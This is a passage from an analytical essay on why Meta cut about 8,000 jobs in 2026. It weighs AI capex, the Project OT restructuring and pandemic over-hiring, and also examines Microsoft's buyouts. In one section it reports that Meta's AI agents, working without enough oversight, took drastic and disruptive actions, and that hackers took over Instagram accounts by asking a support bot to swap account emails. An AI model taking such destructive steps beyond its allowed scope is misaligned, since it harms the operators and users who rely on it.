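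The other reply is that the layoffs were meant to reassure investors, as Axios suggested. Investors disliked the spending. When Meta raised its capex forecast on 29 April, its shares fell 9% in after-hours trading, The Next Web reported. In October they fell 7% in a day after Meta raised the bottom of the forecast again and declined to give a forecast for 2027, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). A company in this position might cut jobs to show investors that it can control its costs, and this could work even if the cuts saved little.

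Meta may have had a growing need for investors' goodwill. It plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports that Meta told shareholders in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Expecting to raise that much would give Meta a reason to look frugal first. But this news came six months after the layoffs, and it does not show that Meta's executives were already thinking this way in April.

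The reply about margins is better than the one about investors because it can be checked against Meta's accounts. If the layoffs had saved only $100 million, nobody could seriously claim that Meta made them to protect its margin. The reply about investors is consistent with almost any amount of savings, since a small cut can be a signal as easily as a large one. It also fits poorly with the events of late April, when investors had known about the layoffs for six days and still sold the shares after hearing the new capex forecast. They might have sold more without the layoffs, but there is no way to tell.

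Neither reply explains why Meta chose 10%. If a budget gap determined the number, someone at Meta must have calculated how much payroll to cut, and the published accounts cannot show whether anyone did. They do show that AI spending was putting pressure on Meta's profit and cash, and that the layoffs relieved a small part of it. That is consistent with a budget trade-off, but the accounts would look much the same if Meta had cut the jobs because it had too many people and the savings were a side benefit. On the earnings call, Zuckerberg spoke of "streamlining our teams so they aren't bigger than they need to be".

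### Whether this view denies that AI was the cause

Zuckerberg denied that AI was replacing the workers, but the capex he blamed for the layoffs was mostly for AI. By his reasoning, the 8,000 people would have kept their jobs if Meta had not been building AI data centers, whose cost it needed to offset. The Next Web's headline, that the layoffs were "about capex, not AI productivity", is easy to misread as a claim that they were unrelated to AI.

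If this view is right, spending on AI caused the layoffs, but the layoffs are poor evidence of what AI can do, because a company could make the same cuts to pay for a new headquarters.

If Zuckerberg's denial was truthful, it counts against the claim that AI was doing the work of the employees Meta cut. It also counts against the charge of AI washing, since he gave AI spending as the reason for the cuts, and on this view it was. Skeptics who quote him and also accuse Meta of AI washing therefore have to argue that he was wrong or insincere about the trade-off between jobs and AI spending.

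## The view that expected AI productivity drove Meta's cuts

People who doubt Zuckerberg's denial that AI efficiency was driving the layoffs think Meta cut jobs because its leaders expected AI to make many employees unnecessary. Three months before the denial, Zuckerberg said that one very talented person could now finish projects that used to need a big team. Barchart quotes a similar remark, that Meta was "elevating individual contributors and flattening teams" and would "get a lot more done" as a result.

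The public remarks are mostly about output, which does not establish whether expected AI productivity drove the cuts. If AI lets each engineer do twice as much, a company can halve the team or build twice as many products, and Li told investors in April that Meta leaned toward building more. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineering director, argued in an interview reposted by Daily AI News that Meta's users could not absorb ten times as many new features, so the logical alternative was to employ fewer people. He was only reasoning about what Meta might do, but evidence of what its leaders had planned came out in August.

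### Project OT

On 26 August 2026 Reuters published Katie Paul's investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, Paul used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and interviewed more than 20 people with knowledge of the company.

In January, at their annual retreat at Zuckerberg's compound in Hawaii, Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups would supervise the agents. Reuters based this description on a planning document and three people familiar with the project. Thus, about four months before the layoffs, Meta's leaders clearly expected AI to replace workers.

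Two of the three people said executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. In another document, a human-resources executive projected the layoffs would match or exceed the cuts of around 25% that Meta had made three years earlier. A quarter of Meta's staff at the end of 2025 would be about 19,700 people, nearly two and a half times the number it dismissed in May. Meta planned two waves of layoffs, in May and November, and also intended to close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers.

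Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, says in *The Pulse* (2026) that he suspects Meta was planning to lay off 30% to 40% of its workforce. The 25% projection is firmer because it comes from one of Meta's own documents.

Some of the ideas predated the retreat. In 2025 two senior executives, Alex Schultz and Naomi Gleit, visited Asia and admired how startups there had organized themselves around AI. Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, ran a pilot with five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. They built prototypes in four weeks instead of following the usual six-month planning cycle, according to Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. An internal "AI-Native Playbook" then urged other teams to copy the model. It proposed replacing teams of 10 to 20 specialists with pods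 of three to five people, with fewer layers of management and the single job title "builder". By June 2026 at least 11 units had adopted some version of it.

The playbook is weaker evidence about layoffs than the 60% scenarios are. Meta could replace a team of 15 with one pod of five and need 10 fewer people, or it could split the team into three pods and keep everyone. Archibong promoted the pods as a way to explore more ideas at less cost.

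Project OT was also partly a budget trade-off. TechSpot reports that, according to people familiar with the planning, Meta meant to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers. That fits the jump in stock-based pay in Meta's accounts. The plan could therefore have produced cuts both because Meta expected AI to raise productivity and because it wanted money to pay AI engineers.

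On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg met senior executives and halted planning for the second wave of layoffs. Meta still carried out the first wave the next day, laying off 10% of its employees.

Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed and had two waves, and that some scenarios involved cuts of up to 60%. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority work such as producing training data. But it said that the 60% applied only to certain teams and that it had never intended to cut the whole company by that much. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta would not name the teams but said that the exercise had excluded several major units and that the scenarios had always included moving people to other work. It also said that "we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise".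 Leaders had dropped the second wave before deciding how many people would lose their jobs.

This fairly corrects anyone who took the story to mean that Meta planned to dismiss 60% of its staff. It also means that subtracting the May layoffs from the 25% projection doesn't give the size of the November cuts. But it does little to rebut the claim that expectations about AI influenced the layoffs, because although companies run scenarios they never use, Meta had scheduled a first wave for May and carried it out.

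In the reply, Meta included cutting costs among the project's aims, which is more useful to a skeptic. A team might have been a candidate for a 60% cut because managers expected agents to do its work, or because Meta no longer much wanted what the team produced. Without the scenarios, we can't tell how often each reason applied.

### More code, but not nearly as many more features

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, posted figures in early June on what the company's engineers were producing. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure were up 220% on the year before, but changes that reached users as new or improved features were up only 36%.

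Some of the extra code may have been worthless, but a gap like this can arise even if all the code is good, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a team spends ten weeks on a feature: four writing the code and six deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and releasing it. If agents let the team write code 3.2 times as fast, the writing takes 1.25 weeks and the whole feature takes 7.25. The team can then deliver 38% more features a year, which is close to Bosworth's figure. The four-to-six split is invented, but any team that spends more than half its time on other tasks will see a similar effect.

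The two figures also count different things. Users never directly see most changes to internal infrastructure, such as a faster way of storing data. Agents may split a job into more changes than a person would, which increases the count without getting more done.

Some of the extra code caused trouble. TechSpot reports that infrastructure teams posted about "reliability warning signs" in March. According to an April post, agents without enough oversight were taking drastic, disruptive steps that a person probably wouldn't take. Serious technical and security incidents rose 40% in a year, and the time employees spent dealing with them rose 70%, so the average incident took about a fifth more time. In June, hackers used Meta's new AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant account. Orosz writes that they only had to ask the bot to replace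 the email address on an account.

If code changes roughly tripled while incidents rose 40%, incidents per change fell by more than half. But this is little help to a team that has just lost engineers, because the total number of incidents determines how much time the team spends fixing them.

Reuters took the data as a sign that agents were failing to deliver the productivity gains Meta had hoped for. That is right if Meta hoped to shrink teams by 60%. To maintain its output after losing 60% of its people, a team would have to produce 2.5 times as much per person, a gain of 150%. Meta's gain in features was less than a quarter of that.

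A 10% cut requires a much smaller productivity gain, about 11% per person. If roughly the same number of people produced 36% more features, Meta could in principle have matched the previous year's output with about 26% fewer people. This calculation probably overstates how much AI reduced the need for staff, because other changes may have contributed to the increase, a count of features ignores how useful they are, and recruiters and lawyers don't build features. Still, Bosworth's figures are much weaker evidence against the layoffs Meta made than against the plan it abandoned, because AI may have freed enough engineering time for a 10% cut in some teams.

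Meta declined to comment on the data, which is now rather old. Bosworth's post came before the much stronger models of autumn 2026 and Muse Wonder. In Meta's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder the company's first frontier model and said he was "seeing velocity across the board" (Meta, 2026). *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's engineers adopted a new way of working to build an app for Facebook groups. The gap may well have narrowed since June, although one app is a small sample and "velocity" could as easily mean more code as more features. Even so, only the expectation of the autumn models could have influenced the May layoffs.

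### Seven thousand transfers and a promise

Along with the layoffs, Meta moved about 7,000 people to new AI-related projects. Paul reports in *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* that the two measures together affected about 20% of Meta's workforce. Some of the engineers went to a unit called Applied AI Engineering, where they wrote software problems for AI models to train on. Meta said this data helped train a model it released in July. Many of the engineers complained that the work was rote, and Meta later let some of them return to their old teams.

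TechSpot reports that transfers and layoffs together had reduced some engineering units by as much as 30% by the end of May. Orosz puts the reduction at 30% to 40% for some teams and says they struggled with their workloads. He also talked with teams that had lost key engineers who knew things nobody else did. This is good evidence that AI agents had not replaced the engineers in those teams. If agents had already been doing their work, the departures would have caused little disruption.

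The need to pay for data centers also doesn't easily explain the transfers, because Meta still had to pay the 7,000 people. The transfers make more sense if Meta's leaders thought that the old teams could manage with fewer engineers, or that training data was worth more than what those teams would have built. In either case, Meta needed thousands of people to help create the agents that were supposed to take over its daily work.

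In his memo of 20 May, Zuckerberg wrote that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". Employees replied by quoting "company-wide" and "expect" back to him. They had reason to be wary after Reuters' April report of a second round. Zuckerberg had called off planning for that round only the night before the memo.

Reuters could not establish why he did so. Employees were by then in open revolt over the layoffs and the tracking software, which many believed was training their replacements. Favorable answers in Meta's half-yearly staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. The agents were disappointing, and some investors were asking what Meta had gained from its spending. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, attributes the failure to AI that "wasn't good enough". This is plausible, but Reuters did not go that far, and the revolt alone might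 explain the decision.

The reversal counts somewhat against the idea that Meta was cutting staff only to pay for chips. Meta had raised its capex forecast three weeks earlier, so it needed savings more, yet it gave up the second round of cuts. Loss of confidence in the agents would explain this better. But a revolt would have been a reason to stop the cuts whatever their purpose.

In June, Zuckerberg admitted mistakes in the overhaul and again ruled out more layoffs in 2026, according to Gupta's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). He also acknowledged concerns about how much Meta was now asking of its managers. Under the new structure, a unit head could oversee 30 to 50 people, while the leaders of individual pods handled daily work without formal authority. One pod leader complained of getting neither manager training nor access to the tools for rating staff.

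Zuckerberg went further at a town hall at the start of July. He said that agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months, and that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He said executives had been "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when they began planning the restructuring in January and February, and that his "top people" had worried Meta would not adapt fast enough. He still expected benefits within three to six months.

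*Zuckerberg 'Admits' Meta's Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026) quotes most of these remarks from Reuters, but they do not quite support its title. Zuckerberg was talking about the restructuring, which included the pods and the transfers as well as the layoffs. He did confirm that Meta restructured because of a forecast about agents, and that the forecast had been too optimistic.

Meta's promise expires at the end of the year, and the company appears to have kept it so far, with no sign of a second company-wide round by early December. But it has continued to cut jobs locally. In November its French subsidiary was finalizing an agreement for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave, according to La Lettre's *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026). Ficca (2026), in *Meta supprime un tiers de ses effectifs en France*, describes the departures as voluntary. They amount to about 0.1%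 of Meta's worldwide staff, so they do not break the promise, but they show why employees noticed the word "company-wide". The promise would also have allowed layoffs like those in March, when Meta cut hundreds of people across several teams, as The American Bazaar noted.

### Can Zuckerberg's April denial be true?

On 30 April, Zuckerberg told staff that the layoffs had nothing to do with AI-native teams or agents. On the face of it, this was false, because the May layoffs were the first wave of a plan to build an "AI native" company around agents. The November wave was still on Meta's schedule when he spoke.

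He may have meant only that agents were not yet doing the work of the people Meta was about to dismiss. That was probably true for most of them, and that reading would fit his remark that efficiency from AI tools was not driving the layoffs. But it does not make the rest of his denial true, because the AI-native teams were an essential part of Project OT.

The plan may also have changed. In March, Reuters' sources described layoffs of 20% or more, and by mid-April the figure for May was 10%. Perhaps Meta's leaders had reduced the first wave to what the budget required and postponed the cuts that depended on agents until November. The denial would then have been true of the May layoffs. However, the published documents don't show that Meta's leaders separated the two kinds of cuts, and after the March report they had told senior managers to say that jobs would "evolve" because of AI.

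A better explanation is that rising AI costs gave Meta a reason to want a smaller payroll, and the expectation that agents would soon make up for the missing people made a 10% cut seem safe. Managers without that expectation might have resisted the cut or settled for 5%. This would explain why Li did not say how much of the cut was due to AI efficiencies when Squali asked her, since the two causes may not have been separable. It would also make Zuckerberg's remark about "two major cost centers" true and his denial misleading.

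He may also have told anxious employees what he thought would calm them. His July remarks make this more likely, because he described the optimism about agents as part of the thinking in January and February, well before the denial. They do not prove it, because he could have believed in April that the layoffs and the wider restructuring were separate decisions.

In *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI*, Logothetis reports that Umar Ruhi, a professor at the University of Ottawa, called the layoffs a mix of genuine AI-driven restructuring and AI washing. Project OT is strong evidence of the restructuring, but it weakens the charge of AI washing. If the forecast about agents did drive the layoffs, Zuckerberg did nearly the opposite of AI washing in April, when he denied a real connection between the layoffs and AI.

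### How many of the 8,000 jobs?

Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the 8,000 people lost their jobs because managers expected AI to do their work. Reuters' documents establish that this expectation was central to the plan, but the published details do not include a breakdown of the May cuts by team or the calculation that produced 10%. It is also not publicly known which teams had scenarios for a 60% cut, or whether those teams lost more people in May than others.

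The limited information about engineers is ambiguous. According to Orosz, Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers, the same share as across the whole company. If Meta had chosen jobs mainly by what AI does well, we would expect it to have laid off a larger share of its programmers. But it also moved many engineers out of their teams, so those teams shrank by far more than 10%. Meta may have thought that AI could do much of these engineers' old work but preferred to keep them for its AI projects.

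Twenty-six Meta employees have sued the company, claiming that it used AI to choose people for the layoffs and disproportionately selected those on medical, parental or family leave, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*. Meta has said that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions, but that statement does not mention layoffs. If the claim is true, AI affected who lost their jobs, but that is a separate question from why Meta made the cuts. Meta could have used the same software to pick 8,000 people for a cut that had nothing to do with AI. The case may still provide relevant evidence, because a court could require Meta to disclose how it drew up the list.

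## Whether over-hiring fits the headcount record

Andreessen blamed layoffs like these on over-hiring after the start of the pandemic, and Meta's headcount nearly doubled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022. But before the April 2026 cuts, Meta had already announced 21,000 job cuts to reverse that growth, and its headcount had then started rising again. A skeptic who blames over-hiring therefore has to say which period's hiring was excessive.

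The table uses figures from the two companies' annual reports. HCAMag's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce* (2026) collects the Meta figures from 2022 on. Meta's fiscal year ends in December and Microsoft's in June. Revenue per employee is revenue for the fiscal year divided by headcount at year-end.

| Year | Meta staff | Meta revenue | Meta revenue per employee | Microsoft staff | Microsoft revenue | Microsoft revenue per employee |
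|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44,942 | $70.7 billion | $1.57 million | 144,000 | $125.8 billion | $0.87 million |
| 2020 | 58,604 | $86.0 billion | $1.47 million | 163,000 | $143.0 billion | $0.88 million |
| 2021 | 71,970 | $117.9 billion | $1.64 million | 181,000 | $168.1 billion | $0.93 million |
| 2022 | 86,482 | $116.6 billion | $1.35 million | 221,000 | $198.3 billion | $0.90 million |
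| 2023 | 67,317 | $134.9 billion | $2.00 million | 221,000 | $211.9 billion | $0.96 million |
| 2024 | 74,067 | $164.5 billion | $2.22 million | 228,000 | $245.1 billion | $1.08 million |
| 2025 | 78,865 | $201.0 billion | $2.55 million | 228,000 | $281.7 billion | $1.24 million |

### Boom, correction and regrowth

Meta hired roughly in line with its sales until the end of 2021, with staff growing by 60% in two years and revenue by 67%. In 2022, it added another 14,500 people while revenue fell by 1%. But the December 2022 headcount still included most of the 11,000 people Meta had laid off that November. Without them, revenue per employee would have been about $1.5 million, almost the same as in 2019.

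The 2023 layoffs left Meta with 6% fewer employees at the end of that year than at the end of 2021, although its revenue was 14% higher. Over the next two years it added about 11,500 people, an increase of 17%, while revenue rose by 49%.

Meta lost almost all of this regrowth in the first half of 2026. Its headcount of about 75,500 at the end of June still included the 8,000 people it laid off in May. Without them, it would have been about 67,500, within 200 of the figure for the end of 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez had estimated in May that 71,000 would remain, but Meta was also shrinking in other ways. It had 77,896 employees at the end of March, according to The Washington Times (2026), citing Reuters, so its headcount had fallen by 2,400 by the end of June, not counting the layoffs. Its revenue for the 12 months to June was $228 billion, so the 67,500 remaining employees were supporting a business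 with 69% more revenue than in 2023.

Microsoft shows less sign of having hired out of proportion to its business. Its staff grew by 53% between 2019 and 2022, while its revenue grew by 58%, though in the last of those years staff grew by 22% and revenue by 18%. Its headcount has barely changed since. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives about 223,000 employees in June 2026, 1% more than four years earlier. Microsoft (2026) reports revenue of $90.0 billion for the quarter that ended that month, 18% more than a year earlier. Headcount fell by 2% over the same year.

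Acquisitions complicate the comparison. Activision Blizzard, the game company Microsoft bought in October 2023, had about 13,000 employees at the end of 2022. The rest of Microsoft has therefore probably shrunk since the boom.

### The reasons given for earlier rounds

Meta has explained its layoffs differently almost every time. The table relies mainly on HCAMag and Quiroz-Gutierrez for the rounds up to 2025 and on SiliconANGLE's *Meta cuts 10% of staff, cancels 6,000 open roles* (2026) for the early rounds of 2026.

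| Meta's layoffs | Jobs | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 11,000 | Zuckerberg had hired too many people in the pandemic |
| 2023 | 10,000 | A "year of efficiency" |
| Early 2025 | About 3,600 | Poor performance |
| January 2026 | About 1,500 | Less investment in virtual reality |
| March 2026 | About 700 | Restructuring of several teams |
| May 2026 | About 8,000 | Efficiency and offsetting other investments |

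HCAMag puts the two early rounds of 2026 at about 1,700 jobs together, 500 fewer than SiliconANGLE does.

Meta gave over-hiring as its main explanation only in 2022, when Zuckerberg told employees "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." Quartz (2026) attributes both that round of layoffs and the next to a falling share price and post-pandemic demand that never arrived. Meta's 2026 email to laid-off employees repeated Gale's reasons almost word for word and did not mention earlier hiring mistakes. The omission is only modest evidence against over-hiring, because a second admission within four years would have been more embarrassing than the first.

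The 2025 round is more informative. Meta dismissed about 3,600 people it considered poor performers, yet ended the year with 4,800 more employees than it had at the start. If Meta had believed it was overstaffed, it could easily have left those 3,600 jobs empty.

Meta's capital spending also moved differently in 2026 than in the earlier correction. In 2023 it fell by 12%, to $28.1 billion, so Meta was spending less on both staff and equipment. In 2026 Meta cut staff while roughly doubling its capital spending. By October the forecast was $135–145 billion, Gerut reports. Over-hiring could explain why Meta had jobs to cut in both years, but it cannot explain why investment fell alongside the 2023 cuts and rose sharply alongside those in 2026.

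Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023. UC Today's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Voluntary Buyout to Employees* (2026) says those cuts followed rapid hiring during the pandemic. Microsoft cut another 15,000 jobs in 2025, about 6,000 in May and 9,000 in July. *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the company said it needed fewer layers of management and simpler products, procedures and roles. UC Today reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented the 2025 cuts as a strategic shift toward AI and cloud infrastructure.

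These cuts reduced Microsoft's headcount by much less than their announced size. Headcount was the same in June 2023 as a year earlier, despite the 10,000 cuts. It fell by only 5,000 in the year to June 2026, which began with the 9,000 layoffs of July 2025. Microsoft was evidently hiring thousands of people for other jobs while it made cuts, so the size of a layoff is a poor measure of how many surplus employees the company had.

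### Could a pandemic surplus have lasted until 2026?

A company can usually remove a surplus of employees within four years without layoffs, by not replacing people who leave. For example, a company that employs 100 people but needs only 90 can remove the surplus in two years if five people resign each year and it replaces none of them. Meta had this option and also dismissed thousands of people, yet it chose to increase its headcount in both 2024 and 2025. That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that it had knowingly employed thousands of people it didn't need since 2022.

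The strongest version of the over-hiring claim is that Meta was overstaffed in some teams and understaffed in others. A recruiter hired in 2021 cannot simply become an AI researcher in 2025. Meta could have kept too many recruiters and program managers throughout, while its total headcount rose because it was hiring engineers. This version is consistent with the totals in the table, but it needs evidence about particular teams and an explanation of why two large rounds of layoffs, made specifically to correct over-hiring, missed these people.

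Andreessen's claim fits Microsoft's totals somewhat better. The company's headcount has never fallen far below its 2022 level, so any surplus from the boom could still be there. Yet its revenue grew by 42% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025 with only 3% more staff. Unless the surplus was very large, we would expect that growth to have created useful work for much of it.

### Newer hires and changed priorities

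Over-hiring after 2023 fits Meta's record better in one respect, because the company added enough people in that period to account for the cuts without counting pandemic hiring. It added about 11,500 people in 2024 and 2025 and lost about 11,400 in the first half of 2026, counting the May layoffs. The near match may be a coincidence, and it does not mean that the people who left were recent hires.

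Meta was hiring for specific purposes in those years. In October 2025, it was adding staff in advertising, infrastructure, regulatory compliance, Reality Labs and its new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, an AI software company. Condia's *Meta’s $51B Q3 report signals major talent restructure ahead* (2025) noted that headcount was 8% higher than a year earlier, even though Meta was cutting about 600 jobs in AI. Like Scale AI, Meta evidently decided that some of its AI teams had too many people.

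Meta also warned investors that month that pay would be its second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, because the people it had hired during 2025 would be on the payroll for a full year (Newsday, 2025). Perhaps Meta hired more people than it could comfortably afford, but dismissing other employees to keep the AI researchers it had hired would be a budget trade-off.

Reality Labs is the clearest case of changed priorities. In October 2025 it was among the areas where Meta was adding staff. In January 2026 Meta laid off about 1,500 people there, roughly a tenth of the division, and closed four of its virtual-reality game studios. A division could go from hiring to layoffs within months without any change in how much work AI could do.

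According to HCAMag, Meta cut the Reality Labs budget by 30%. If staff had fallen by the same proportion, about 4,500 of its 15,000 employees would have left, 3,000 more than left in January. Many of those additional 3,000 could have gone in the May layoffs. But Reality Labs lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, only 1% less than a year earlier, so there was little sign that the operation was much smaller by June. Some severance costs may have offset the savings.

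The decline of virtual reality is probably the best candidate for a non-AI cause. Meta had been losing money on the technology for years, and any company might eventually have scaled it back. But AI gave Meta another use for the money, so although some virtual reality jobs might have disappeared anyway, others might have lasted several more years without AI.

### Which jobs went in May?

HCAMag's report, published when Meta announced the layoffs, said the affected teams included recruiting, sales, middle management and products unrelated to AI. It also said the cuts were concentrated in content moderation, sales support, program management and less specialized engineering, which it called areas that AI systems "are being built to replicate". But the report appeared almost a month before employees learned who would lose their jobs, and it gives no numbers for any of these groups, so it shows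 what people expected but is weak evidence of what happened.

Meta's earlier cuts may have influenced HCAMag's list. The March layoffs affected Facebook, recruiting, sales and global operations as well as Reality Labs. US employers planning mass layoffs generally have to notify state governments, and the notices often list the job titles affected. Those titles would be much better evidence than the list, but they would cover only US jobs.

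If the list is roughly right, it does not point to a single cause. A company that has just closed 6,000 open roles needs fewer recruiters, whether or not AI can screen applicants. Cuts to management fit Project OT's plan for small pods, but they would also fit an ordinary attempt to reduce bureaucracy, such as Microsoft's in 2025. Cuts to content moderation and sales support are more plausibly due to AI replacing workers, or being expected to, since it can already do some of this work. Cuts to products unrelated to AI look most like a change of priorities.

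The one firmer figure is Orosz's 10% job-cut rate for engineers, which matches the overall rate. If Meta had been correcting years of uneven hiring, we would expect some occupations to lose much more than others. A nearly equal rate looks more like a company-wide target that managers had to meet. Still, engineering is a broad category, and a 10% average could include teams that lost nobody and teams that lost a third of their staff.

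### How profits can hide a surplus

Defenders of the over-hiring explanation can reply that rising revenue per employee does not prove a company needs all its employees. According to Angelo, Andreessen sees overstaffing as a problem that has lingered in companies for years. This is plausible for Meta. It kept 43% of its revenue as operating profit in the second quarter of 2025, so managers who wanted to hire more people would probably have met less resistance than at a struggling company.

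Much of Meta's revenue growth also requires little extra labor. Meta reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it showed 14% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more per ad. The higher price alone raised revenue by 12%, without requiring 12% more employees. A team with too little to do can therefore look increasingly productive just because advertisers are paying more.

Revenue per employee shows that Meta's staff grew faster than its business in 2022, but it does not measure how many people the company needed in 2026. At the 2019 level of $1.57 million per employee, Meta's 2025 revenue would have justified a staff of nearly 128,000, an implausible 49,000 more than it had.

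This reply defends the claim that Meta was overstaffed, but it weakens the claim that AI had nothing to do with the layoffs. If high profits had let Meta keep surplus staff for years, something must have made it act in 2026. The obvious candidates are the cost of AI and the hopes for agents. The surplus would then help explain why Meta could cut 10% of its staff, and AI would explain why it did so in May 2026.

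A defender could still argue that Meta would have cut some of the jobs in 2026 anyway. It had laid off people in 2022, 2023 and 2025 for reasons other than AI. If it would have dismissed another 3,600 poor performers, AI would account for the other 4,400 layoffs, a little over half. But Meta more than replaced the people it dismissed in 2025, so a repeat of that round would not have reduced its headcount, whereas the May layoffs did.

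### Too many people, or less for them to do?

Even perfect headcount data could not show whether a company had over-hired or had come to need fewer staff. In the example of the billing team, 10 of the 100 people may have had too little to do since 2022, or all 100 may have been busy until a chatbot took over a tenth of the questions this spring. In either case, if the company lays off 10 people, the record shows staff falling from 100 to 90 and revenue per employee rising by 11%.

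The difference is what the 10 people were doing before the cut. If the number of questions per employee had been low since 2022, the company over-hired. If it was normal until the chatbot arrived and then dropped, AI reduced the need for staff. If it was still normal on the day of the layoffs, the managers were relying on a forecast, or the finance department wanted the money. In that case the remaining 90 would soon be overloaded, like the engineering teams Orosz described, which probably had few idle engineers.

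Meta's headcount excludes contractors, who do much of its content moderation, so AI could take over a large part of that work without changing the headcount. Meta could also replace employees with contractors, which would raise its revenue per employee even though the work still needed as many people as before.

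## What explains Microsoft's buyouts

Microsoft set a rule for who could take its April buyout, and eligible employees decided whether to leave. A list of who left would therefore be weaker evidence of Microsoft's motives than a list of people it laid off. But Microsoft chose the eligibility rule, and some explanations of the buyouts fit that rule much better than others.

### Who qualified and what they received

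The voluntary retirement program was the first in Microsoft's 51-year history, Halverson reported in The Seattle Times. US employees qualified if their age and years of service added up to at least 70 and they ranked no higher than senior director (level 67 on Microsoft's internal scale). People on sales incentive plans were not eligible. HRD's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce* gives the example of a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company, who reaches 70. A 45-year-old colleague with 20 years' service would reach 65 and get no offer, even if the two did the same job.

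Microsoft sent out the terms on 7 May and gave employees 30 days to decide. The cash payment ranged from 8 to 39 weeks of base pay, according to an internal summary seen by GeekWire. People Matters reports that employees at level 64 received one week's pay for every six months of service, and those at levels 65 to 67 received two. The 52-year-old's 18 years of service would earn 36 weeks' pay at level 64 and 72 weeks at level 65, which the cap reduces to 39. On a base salary of $200,000, the payment would be about $138,000 at level 64 or $150,000 at level 65.

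Microsoft also paid for a year of healthcare and let people buy coverage for up to four more years, or until they qualified for Medicare, the public insurance most Americans get at 65. Its standard layoff package subsidizes only six months and has no extended coverage, according to Avier Advisors, a financial planning firm. Unvested stock awards continued to vest for six months, or for 12 months for people with at least 24 years' service. Some long-serving employees could keep all their eligible awards on the original schedule.

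On its April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) forecast a charge of about $900 million for the program, or about one day's revenue, according to GeekWire. If about 2,600 people accepted, as Coleman's figure of "more than 30%" suggests, the charge would be nearly $350,000 per person. This is more than twice the cash payment in the example, although the charge presumably covers healthcare and stock too. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported that the program had cost less than expected but did not give the final amount. Perhaps fewer people accepted than it had planned for.

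### The reasons Microsoft gave

*More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) reports that Coleman's memo of 23 April said the program would let people "take that next step on their own terms". That gives employees a reason to like the offer but does not explain why Microsoft wanted some of them to leave. *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Coleman also said in April that the company aimed to move faster and simplify its operations.

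Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave investors a similar reason six days later. She said headcount had fallen over the past year as the company built teams that "operate with pace and agility", and that it would fall again in the fiscal year starting in July. Business Today (2026) reported that her memo to staff before the call described smaller, more focused teams with clearer responsibilities. Even without AI, a company could want smaller, faster teams with clearer responsibilities.

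On the same call, Hood forecast capex of more than $40 billion for the quarter ending in June and roughly $190 billion for calendar 2026, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices. The quarter's capex came to $41 billion, and in July she forecast more than $50 billion for the next quarter. She also lowered the 2026 forecast to about $175 billion, but only because an accounting change would move some data center leases out of capex.

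Hood did not say that the buyouts would help pay for any of this, but others made that connection. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, wrote that Microsoft was looking for ways to cut costs and reinvest the savings in data centers. The Next Web's *Microsoft offers voluntary retirement to 7% of US workers* called the trade-off "explicit" without quoting anyone at Microsoft who described one. The article does give some circumstantial evidence. In March, Microsoft had frozen hiring in its Azure cloud business and in North American sales but exempted the teams working on AI and on Copilot, its AI assistant. Nadella had also called the company's headcount of more than 220,000 a "massive disadvantage" in the AI race.

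### The July layoffs

At the start of July, Business Insider reported that Microsoft was about to cut about 5,500 of its roughly 220,000 employees, or around 2.5%. Barth (2026), summarizing the report in *Microsoft's workforce reduction strategy*, wrote that the round would be smaller than the cut of nearly 4% a year earlier, partly because of the buyouts. On 6 July, Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1%.

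Barth infers that Microsoft counted how many people had accepted the buyout, then laid off enough people to reach its headcount target. The timing fits, because the decision period ended about a month before the layoffs. The two measures together removed about 7,400 people, fewer than the 9,000 Microsoft laid off in July 2025. If Barth is right, Microsoft treated a retirement in one team as a substitute for a layoff in another. This makes sense if the goal was a smaller payroll, but not if AI had taken over particular jobs.

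The buyouts cannot have fully replaced layoffs, though. The July cuts fell mostly on the Xbox and commercial divisions, and salespeople on incentive plans had not been eligible for the buyout.

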